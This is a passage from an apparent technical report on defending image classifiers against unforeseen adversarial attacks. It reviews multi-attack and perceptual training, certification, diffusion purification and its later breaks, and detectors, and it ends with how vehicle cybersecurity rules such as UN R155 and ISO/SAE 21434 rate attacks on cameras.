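The proof starts from the fact that T contains S, so the most damaging images in S(x) and T(x) both belong to T(x). Their features are therefore at most V(h, T) apart on average. The classifier multiplies that distance by at most σ, and the loss multiplies the result by at most ρ.

If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation over T is 0.1, the extra loss is at most 0.2, so the hospital's loss of 0.30 can rise no higher than 0.50. If warping moves the features much further and the variation is 1.5, the limit on the extra loss is 3. That limit is useless because, under the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier that gives every patient a 50 percent chance of cancer has a loss of only 0.69.

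Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. A more serious problem is that developers cannot calculate it, because they don't know T. They can measure variation only over S. To connect the two, the theory needs an expansion function s, which satisfies

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every feature extractor the model could learn. It must also increase with its input and shrink to zero as its input does. If s(v) = 4v, a measured variation of 0.025 over S guarantees a variation of at most 0.1 over T. Developers could then lower the limit by reducing the variation over S, even without knowing what T contains.

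An expansion function does not always exist. If S contains only the unaltered image, the variation over S is zero for every model, while the variation over T can be large. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when S is an ℓp ball and T also includes a second one. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured variation in 315 saved versions of a small network under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and a straight line with a fairly gentle slope lay above all the points.

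Drawing that line required examples from T. A carmaker could repeat the exercise for projected light only after identifying it as a threat. For an unnamed attack, the expansion function remains an assumption that nobody can check.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later proved a related bound that does not require T to contain S. It adds together how far each of two attacks can move the model's class scores, the numbers it compares to choose an answer. Developers can measure this distance for the attack they know, but not for the unknown one.

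### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct approach is to train on more types of attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes two ways to combine them. In both, the training program makes one altered copy of each image per attack, then adjusts the model to reduce either the average loss over the copies or the highest loss.

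Suppose a picture of a road sign has a loss of 0.2 with stickers, 0.4 under projected light and 2.4 with a printed pattern. The average objective is 1.0, and all three attacks influence the next adjustment to the model. The worst-case objective is 2.4, and only the printed pattern influences the adjustment. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst-case objective more natural for security.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines the attacks within a single search. Each step compares every type of change and applies the most damaging one, which can produce a stronger attack than running a separate search for each type.

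Training against more attacks takes longer. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial warping and colour-change attacks. The worst-case objective gave 37.4 percent union accuracy after 61 hours of training, and the average objective gave 30.4 percent after 52 hours. Choosing one attack at random for each batch of images gave 30.8 percent after 13 hours.

These results cover attacks on the list, and even some of those may be impossible to resist together. Tramèr and Boneh call two attacks mutually exclusive if every model's error rate, averaged over both, is at least a fixed level. With two classes, such as cancer and no cancer, that level is 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

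### Training on changes that people cannot see

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the list with a single broad set containing every change that a person would not notice. Nobody has an exact formula for human perception, so they used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to two images:

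d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of the network's internal responses to image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. The method works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the search penalises images whose LPIPS distance from the original exceeds a limit.

To check the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers. LPIPS distances calculated with AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the changes.

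The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The four attacks are the same types as above, but the ℓ2 attack is twice as large. The last column shows accuracy under a thorough search for images that cause errors within an LPIPS limit.

| Training | No attack | Union of four attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack only | 86.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, chosen at random | 85.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
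| All four, average loss | 86.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four, worst-case loss | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, with AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks but did better than training on all of them. It also took about a quarter as long as training with the average or worst-case loss. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a version of the method had 32.5 percent union accuracy under five attacks, compared with 12.3 percent for the best model trained on a single attack. The main drawback was lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model classified 94.8 percent of them correctly, 23 points more than the perceptual model.

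Random choice reached a union accuracy of only 0.7 percent here, compared with 30.8 percent in the later test by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues. The two teams used different networks and attack sizes, so developers have reason to be cautious about relying on either result.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain their success by showing that equally visible changes have similar LPIPS distances, whatever their type. The ℓp distances of these changes differ enormously, so no ℓp ball of a usable size would cover them all. But this explanation makes the four attacks look less unforeseen because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the perceptual set already contains a large portion of them.

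The last column of the table is more worrying because the perceptual model failed on nine images in ten under the LPIPS attack, even though the attack's distance limit was half the one used in training. The attack was therefore formally among those the training was meant to cover. A likely reason is that training used a faster, rougher search than the attacker did, and naming the right set of attacks does not help much if training misses the most damaging images in it.

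Perceptual training also doesn't cover attacks that people can see. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude adversarial patches from their threat model, and a sticker on a stop sign would be outside it for the same reason. The method is better suited to defending against hidden tampering with a stored scan than against a passer-by visibly altering a road sign.

LPIPS may not even be necessary. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that a network's internal responses depend mostly on the main object, so the search tends to concentrate its changes in the background. They replaced LPIPS with ordinary ℓ2 distance and looked for the change δ that maximises

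loss( f(x + δ), y ) − λ‖δ‖₂

The search penalizes larger changes δ instead of capping their size. The number λ sets the penalty and follows the same schedule for every image. In practice, the search makes large changes to images the model classifies confidently and almost none to images it already gets badly wrong. Average accuracy under attacks left out of training was 5.9 points higher than with the leading comparable methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points higher on ImageNet-100.

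### Penalising sensitivity

Dai and colleagues used their bound to design another method, variation regularisation. It keeps ordinary adversarial training but adds a penalty to the loss for each image:

λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

The program still searches for an image that fools the model, but it now also searches for two altered versions of an image whose features are far apart, and adjusts the model to bring those features closer together. The method needs only S, but the bound justifies it only if an expansion function exists.

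On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised an ℓ2-trained model's accuracy from 0.8 to 34.4 percent when the attacker could also use warping. Union accuracy over the original attack and four added attacks rose from 0.3 to 11.8 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5 to 85.2 percent. For an ℓ∞-trained model, union accuracy rose from 2.5 to 12.6 percent, but accuracy on unaltered images fell ten points. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy rose only from 2.4 to 3.5 percent, and accuracy on unaltered images still fell six points. Adding the penalty to perceptual training with AlexNet raised accuracy under the LPIPS attack from 9.8 to 30.8 percent but barely changed union accuracy.

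Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, from Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, is a simpler penalty:

λ × max over x′ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here h(x) is the model's vector of class scores. The program measures how far an altered image can move the scores from those of the original, so it searches for one image instead of two. The two penalties are closely related, because if no altered version moves the scores by more than r, any two altered versions have scores at most 2r apart.

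In the test with four attacks, this penalty raised the union accuracy of an ℓ2-trained model from 1.24 to 31.27 percent. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. Reported training time rose from 8.7 to 17.2 hours, but it includes only the time up to each model's best round, so part of the increase may come from training for more rounds. The model slightly outperformed the one trained on all four attacks with the average objective, and took a third of the time to train. This result is the best evidence here that training on one attack can protect against others.

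Results are less encouraging on a longer list of attacks. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models against the twelve attacks described earlier. The two noise penalties compare the scores for an image with those for a randomly altered copy, which avoids the computation a search would need.

| Added penalty | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Average over twelve | Union of twelve |
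|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53 | 50.98 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
| Variation | 82.58 | 51.53 | 50.50 | 5.08 |
| Adversarial ℓ2 | 83.18 | 51.47 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
| Uniform noise | 78.04 | 40.59 | 51.63 | 8.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.65 | 46.12 | 52.06 | 6.28 |

Every penalty helped, but the best union accuracy, 8.36 percent, was still worse than random guessing, and the ℓ2-trained models did no better. That result came from uniform noise, which lowered the model's accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack by ten points. A developer who chose it would give up protection against a known attack for slightly more protection against unknown ones.

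Much of the improvement in union accuracy came from reducing the original model's greatest weakness, warping. Uniform noise raised accuracy under warping from 6.34 to 42.25 percent, while accuracy under the snow attack fell from 36.79 to 33.40 percent. An unnamed attack might exploit a weakness that the penalty does not reduce.

### Larger models and more data

Simply training on more images might also make models robust to unfamiliar attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, including random changes, coloured geometric masks and artistic styles, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong.

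This error rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Moving from the smallest dataset to the largest would therefore help about as much as making the model ten times bigger. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger. Image quality mattered too. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest error rate, 10.3 percent, which was slightly below that of models trained on about 155 times as much data.

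None of these changes was designed to exploit a particular model. The results are therefore relevant to a vandal with spray paint but have little relevance to an attacker who can calculate gradients. In the ImageNet-UA study, a DINOv2 model's accuracy fell to zero under a strong ℓ∞ attack.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on images covered by geometric masks. This made it robust to masks with different shapes, but not to masks in new colours. A person would see the new masks as the same kind of obstruction. In a related test, six volunteers identified over 93 percent of masked images at every difficulty level.

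### Two methods from 2026

Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network addresses attacks of unknown size. It takes the expected attack size as a second input and is trained on attacks of several sizes, with that input set to match. On CIFAR-10 it classified 93.9 percent of unaltered images correctly and 45.2 percent under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 84.1 and 43.1 percent for a model trained only for 8/255. The Threat Conditional Network's two scores appear to come from different settings of the extra input, so an operator who cannot tell whether an attack is under way probably cannot get both at once. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy at 8/255 was only 21.8 percent, against 39.6 percent for a specialised model.

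*TaFD*, from Xie and colleagues, handles different types of attack separately. Pixel attacks mostly alter fine detail, while colour attacks shift broad areas of an image. The training program groups known attacks by such patterns, and a small classifier assigns each incoming image to one of six groups. The main network then processes the image with filters trained for that group.

On CIFAR-100, this raised average accuracy over seven attacks to 31.9 percent, from 25.6 percent for the next best methods. Union accuracy could be no higher than 13.6 percent, the system's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Xie and colleagues also tried attacks designed to send images to the wrong group. These often fooled the small classifier but did not lower the accuracy of the whole system. However, they trained and tested on the same types of attack. The system would still assign an image altered by an unfamiliar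 attack to one of the six groups, and their results do not show whether it would then classify the image correctly.

### What ordinary images cannot teach a model

All these methods start from some guess about the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) found that a learning program with no description of N(x) can still learn, but only by interacting with an attacker or with a program that generates attacks.

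In the most favourable case, the learner can use a perfect attack program. Given a model and a labelled image x, this program either returns an altered version that the model gets wrong or confirms that none exists. Such a program is usually impossible to build, and someone would have to specify N(x), the set of altered versions it must search. With an imperfect program, the robustness guarantee covers only future attacks from that program, and only if it doesn't adapt.

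The learner can also face a real attacker and update itself after every successful attack. Suppose a classifier reports cancer whenever one measurement exceeds a threshold, and there are 1,025 thresholds to choose from. At least one of them, not known in advance, gives the right answer on every image the attacker can submit. If the learner follows the majority of the thresholds that are still possible, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so only one is left after ten mistakes.

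Montasser and colleagues also prove a lower limit. With the same 1,025 thresholds, there are cases in which any learner will suffer at least

½ × log₂(1,025 − 1) = 5

successful attacks. This holds even if the learner has unlimited unaltered scans, because those scans contain no information about which alterations the attacker can make. If there is no limit on the number of possible thresholds, there is none on the number of successful attacks either.

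These algorithms are a long way from a working mammogram classifier, and the researchers say they may not be easy to implement. They also assume that the learner receives the correct answer after each attack. In a hospital, a successful attack could cause the classifier to miss a cancer, and it could learn from the attack only if somebody discovered the mistake.

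## Do certificates, input cleaning and detectors remove the need to know the attack?

Some defences need no description of the attacker during training. A certificate proves that no change to an image within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Purification cleans every image before the model classifies it, and a detector rejects images that look suspicious. Designers often present these methods as protection against any attack.

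### How randomised smoothing certifies an answer

In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only method that could certify a classifier's answers on full-size ImageNet photographs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) train an ordinary classifier on noisy images, then take its most common answer across many noisy copies of the same picture.

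To make each copy, the program adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one the ordinary classifier is most likely to give under this noise. To certify that answer, the program uses 100 copies to guess what it is, then classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how often it appears. The count gives p, a lower confidence bound on the answer's probability under noise. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

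R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No change to the input with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. In the experiments, each certificate had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 98,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a road sign "stop". After an allowance for sampling error, p is about 0.9786, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.03 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.03 = 1.01.

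The proof relies on the noise being spread widely. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, all its possible noisy copies move by d as well, but the old and new clouds of copies still overlap, so only some of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues show that the probability of the original answer cannot fall below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

This stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves "stop" with at least 85 percent of the vote. The result holds for any classifier and any attack inside the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

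On ImageNet, the best smoothed model for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer on 49 percent of images, compared with 37 percent for a radius of 1.0 and 12 percent for 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 percent at a radius of 0.5 to 44 percent at 3.0. The number of copies also limits the radius, which would be only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies agreed.

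Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while a quick vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. A car could use the quick vote but would not have a certificate for each frame. The quick vote also abstains when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force many abstentions without leaving the certified radius.

### What a one-pixel shift does to the radius

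Take a tiny image with four rows of four pixels, black on the left and white on the right. Every row has the values 0, 0, 1, 1. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, every row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1. One value in each row has changed by 1, so the ℓ2 distance is

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

That is about twice the radius of 1.01 in the road-sign example. In a greyscale image 224 pixels high, shifting a full-height black-white edge by one pixel changes the image by a distance of √224, or about 15. The smoothed classifier may well classify the shifted image correctly, but the certificate does not cover it.

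Many invisible pixel attacks also fall outside the radius. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. Larger images tolerate more noise, so they can have larger radii, but the certified region keeps the same shape. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify more than the ℓ2 ball if they know only the classifier's vote under this kind of noise.

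Randomised smoothing can certify regions of other shapes by using other kinds of noise, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). Developers still have to choose the noise, and therefore the shape, before knowing what the attacker will do. Randomised smoothing removes the need to know how an attacker searches for a harmful image, but developers must still assume that the image lies inside the chosen region.

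### Certificates against patches

An ℓ2 ball also describes a sticker poorly. Patch certificates instead cover any change confined to one small region of the image.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) works with any image classifier. It classifies the image repeatedly, each time with a mask covering a different part. The mask positions are close enough together that at least one hides the attacker's whole patch. If all the answers agree, the method returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and adds a second mask, in each position in turn. It returns the minority answer only if the classifier gives the same answer with every second mask. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

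To certify an image, developers check that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then puts a sticker on a stop sign. When a mask hides the sticker, the classifier receives the same pixels as it would from the clean sign under that mask, so it answers "stop", even with a second mask added. When a mask leaves the sticker visible, the classifier may answer "speed limit". But adding the mask that hides the sticker changes the answer back to "stop", so the defence rejects "speed limit".

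*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the method has 83.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and 62.1 percent certified accuracy against a single square patch that covers 2 percent of the pixels, anywhere in the image. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, such a patch is about 32 pixels wide.

Developers therefore don't need to know the sticker's pattern or position, but they have to assume its maximum size and the number of stickers. If no mask is large enough to hide the sticker, the proof fails. Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on their stop sign, so one small mask could not have hidden them all. Developers could allow for two stickers by using more masks at once, but this would hide more of the sign and require many more combinations of masks.

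Larger masks can also hide the important object when it is small. In a mammogram 1,024 pixels square, a patch covering 2 percent of the image would be about 145 pixels wide. A mask of that size could hide a small lesion completely, leaving the classifier with no basis for the right answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover a lamp that darkens the whole picture, whatever the size of the mask.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

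Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image:

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × random noise

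If α is 0.9, for example, the image keeps 95 percent of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about ten times the largest change an 8/255 attack can make to a pixel. The noise should mask the attack but leave enough of the picture for the diffusion model to regenerate the image. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Nie and colleagues wrote that purification methods make no assumptions about the form of attack, and neither the purifier nor the classifier in their method is trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, they reported 70.6 percent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 65.2 percent for the best adversarially trained model of the same size without extra training data.

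DiffPure was also tested on what its paper called unseen threats. Its accuracy was 70.0 percent under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9 percent under ℓ2 attacks and 55.0 percent under spatial warping. Earlier defences designed for unseen attacks had managed at most 40.0, 34.9 and 49.6 percent.

The amount of noise still depends on a guess about the attacker. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the image's content. Nie and colleagues found that the best setting against warping ran the noising process twice as long as the best setting against ℓ∞ attacks. They also acknowledged that DiffPure could not defend against colour changes and was too slow for real-time use, which would rule it out for a car.

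### Why DiffPure's score fell from 71 to 3 percent

To attack DiffPure with full knowledge of it, an evaluator has to calculate gradients through a long chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated the gradients more directly, through a shorter version of the chain, and found a much lower accuracy. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) calculated exact gradients by recomputing each step when needed instead of storing them all.

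DiffPure's randomness also complicates evaluation, because the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single test underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image. If an image gets through 10 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

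Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, therefore counted an image as a failure if any of ten cleaned copies fooled the classifier. They also tested a stronger defence, in which the classifier takes a majority vote over the copies. They then replaced the pixel attack with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. The changes had no ℓp limit but had to stay within a small LPIPS distance, the measure of visible difference used in perceptual training.

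The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Evaluation | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | ℓ∞ attack, gradients from a shortcut | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | ℓ∞ attack, more direct gradients | 46.8 |
| Du and colleagues | ℓ∞ attack, exact gradients, combined result of 50 copies | 42.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | ℓ∞ attack, exact gradients, majority of ten copies | 39.5 |
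| Kassis and colleagues | ℓ∞ attack, exact gradients, all ten copies must be right | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes, majority of 128 copies | 3.1 |

Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier in these tests than the other teams, so small differences between rows mean little. But DiffPure's accuracy in the second row is already well below that of the adversarially trained model it had seemed to beat. The last row is the most relevant to an unknown attacker because it tests smooth changes, while earlier evaluators had concentrated on other kinds of attack. An adversarially trained classifier did no better against these changes, with 0.8 percent accuracy.

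Later research suggests that purification doesn't work as its designers intended. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the robustness largely to randomness, which makes the defence hard to target, and finds that the diffusion models cannot remove an attack. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purification rarely restores a model's original response and more often smooths the attacker's changes. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model so that the cleaning step produces an image that fools the classifier.

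Researchers are still improving the method. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines cleaned versions of an image made at several noise levels. The basic version had 88.3 percent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack that approximated the gradients, and 71.1 percent under a different attack that followed the whole cleaning process. Another version had 87.5 percent accuracy under the second attack and 90.1 percent under the smooth changes from *DiffBreak*. These figures are high, but the tests covered only 128 and 64 images, and the researchers were testing their own defence.

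The more robust version also uses a model of the traces that attacks leave, and developers must train this model on examples of attacks. The basic version needs no such examples, but Wesego and Rooshenas say that developers must choose its settings carefully for each threat model. Under an ℓ2 attack, adding one stabilising term raised its accuracy from 69.2 to 89.0 percent.

All these methods rely on an attack looking different from normal image content. A realistic artificial tumour looks like an ordinary part of a scan, so even a perfect purifier would leave it in.

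### Detectors and the option to abstain

A detector can reject an image instead of classifying it. A hospital could send rejected scans to a second radiologist, and a car could ask the driver to take over. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting attacked images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although many researchers had expected detection to be easier.

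A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 without rejecting altered images.

Suppose a detector is robust on a scan at 8/255 and an attacker changes the scan by 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered scan, the label it gives is correct. If it rejects the scan, the new classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered scan for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original scan is within that distance. Any accepted image it finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

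This search would take far too long in practice, but researchers can use the proof to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than any that researchers had built. One detector's results implied 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.45, while the best existing classifier reached 30 percent. Tramèr suggests that the results looked this strong because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

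The proof applies only to distance measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. The usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy it, so the result leaves open whether detecting stickers is easier than classifying signs that have stickers on them.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, made rejection part of training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give a confident answer everywhere inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the model may stay confident outside it, where its answers are often wrong. Their method instead teaches the model to become less confident as the change δ grows. The target for an altered image is

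λ × (the correct answer) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^ρ

At the edge of the ball, λ is zero and the model should treat every class as equally likely. ρ determines how quickly confidence falls. With ρ = 10, a change half the size of the limit gives a λ of about 0.001, so the target for a mammogram is almost 50 percent cancer and 50 percent healthy. In use, the system rejects any image whose confidence is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the system rejected at most 1 percent of the ordinary images it would have classified correctly.

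"Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training: Generalizing to Unseen Attacks" trains a model to be less confident on attacked images so that they can be rejected. It used only ℓ∞ attacks in training but reported better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger ℓ∞ changes, other ℓp attacks and altered image borders. Its tests included attacks designed to make the model confident in a wrong answer, so the evidence is stronger than for most detectors. But no proof guarantees that confidence will also fall under an unfamiliar kind of attack. Misleading words added to skin images, for example, did not make vision-language models less confident.

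A rejected attack also counts as a success in these robustness scores. That is reasonable if a radiologist has time to read the rejected scan, although an attacker could trigger thousands of rejections to overload the department. It is less reasonable for a car approaching a stop sign, because rejecting the image does not make the car stop. A developer who relies on rejection has to assume that an attack will reduce the model's confidence and that the system can reject the image safely.

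### Defences that later attacks broke

Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and found ways past them. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a common reason for false confidence, which they called obfuscated gradients. A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker, for example through randomness, without removing the images that cause errors, so a standard attack misses those images. Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences with adaptive attacks in 2020, and the problem has continued since. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255.

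| Defence | Earlier attack (%) | Stronger attack (%) | Source of the stronger result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.8 | 49.3 | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 | Lee and Kim |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 | Lee and Kim |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.7 | 2.7 | Kassis and colleagues |

SODEF is added to an existing robust classifier, which had 53.7 percent accuracy without it. SODEF seemed to raise accuracy by four percentage points in the weaker test, but lowered it by four in the stronger one.

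MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise, using the incoming image only as a guide. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation used software that did not calculate gradients through this guidance, so the simulated attacker had almost no useful information. The 2.7 percent accuracy requires all 128 cleaned copies to be classified correctly. With a majority vote, accuracy was 25.8 percent, still far below the original claim.

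A better attack cannot break a correct certificate, because the proof covers every image in the certified region. Purifiers and detectors have no such proof, so their robustness scores depend on the attacks used to test them. A designer may call a method "attack-agnostic" because it needs no attacks for training, but the evidence that it works still comes from a list of attacks, such as the three in DiffPure's test on unseen threats.

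The computing time an attack needs can keep that list short. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that took about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time and covered only 100 images. The researchers ran no further experiments with it because it took so much computation. A purifier can therefore keep a high published score for years because few people have had the computing power to seriously try to break it.

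## What do vehicle and medical-device rules ask developers to assume about attackers?

Regulators who approve cars and medical devices also depend on a list of attacks. The manufacturer writes most of that list, and the rules mostly govern how it does so.

### UN Regulation 155

The main cybersecurity rules for cars are in the current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). It has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States does not apply it, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

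Under R155, a national approval authority must refuse to approve a new vehicle model if the manufacturer has not carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment". The manufacturer must consider every threat in the regulation's annex, plus "any other relevant risk". The annex lists 30 kinds of threat, most of which concern hacked servers, false messages, corrupted updates and malicious software.

Two entries in the annex are similar to the attacks on perception described earlier: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The example given for the second is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention altered road signs, projected patterns or lights aimed at a camera.

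The annex also lists mitigations, which fit these attacks even less well. For interference with sensors, it lists security controls on systems with remote access. These would not stop someone from shining a lamp at a camera, so the carmaker must find another appropriate mitigation. The most useful suggestion, comparing data from several sources, is listed under a different threat, falsified vehicle data.

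It is also debatable whether R155 covers a sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the sticker touches no part of the car. But an approval authority could argue that the camera is an electronic component and that the sticker is a relevant risk to it.

The authority checks the carmaker's documents and then tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented security measures. It tests only a sample of the measures, concentrating on risks that the carmaker rated as high, so it is less likely to test for an attack that the carmaker rated as low risk.

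National authorities choose their own methods and must share them with each other. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, published guidelines that separate the audit of a manufacturer's security processes from the testing of a vehicle. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains for the United Kingdom. They have to identify the risks that a supplier's camera brings and pass security requirements on to the supplier.

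### How ISO/SAE 21434 scores an attack

R155 does not tell manufacturers how to rate a risk. Many use ISO/SAE 21434 for this, a 2021 engineering standard that R155 mentions only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know.

In the standard's threat analysis, engineers first identify what is worth protecting, such as a correct camera image. They then describe how each of these things could be compromised, how bad the result would be, and what steps an attacker would take. They rate how feasible those steps are, combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

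One way of rating feasibility is to estimate the attack potential, meaning the effort and resources an attacker needs. The standard's guidelines give points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
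| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

A higher total means a more difficult attack. Feasibility is high for totals up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

The pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras by Domeke and colleagues shows how a rating can change. The scores below are illustrative, and another engineer could reasonably choose different ones.

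| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 31 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

Before the paper was published, an attacker had to discover that pulsed light could darken a picture and work out how to do it. Afterwards, someone with moderate skill could start from the paper. If the carmaker judges the possible harm to be severe, the risk value in the standard's example matrix rises from 2 to 5, even though the camera is no more vulnerable than before.

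The new rating also depends heavily on judgement. An engineer who scored the window of opportunity as difficult, because the lamp seems to work only at close range, would add six points, bringing the total to 18 and the rating to medium.

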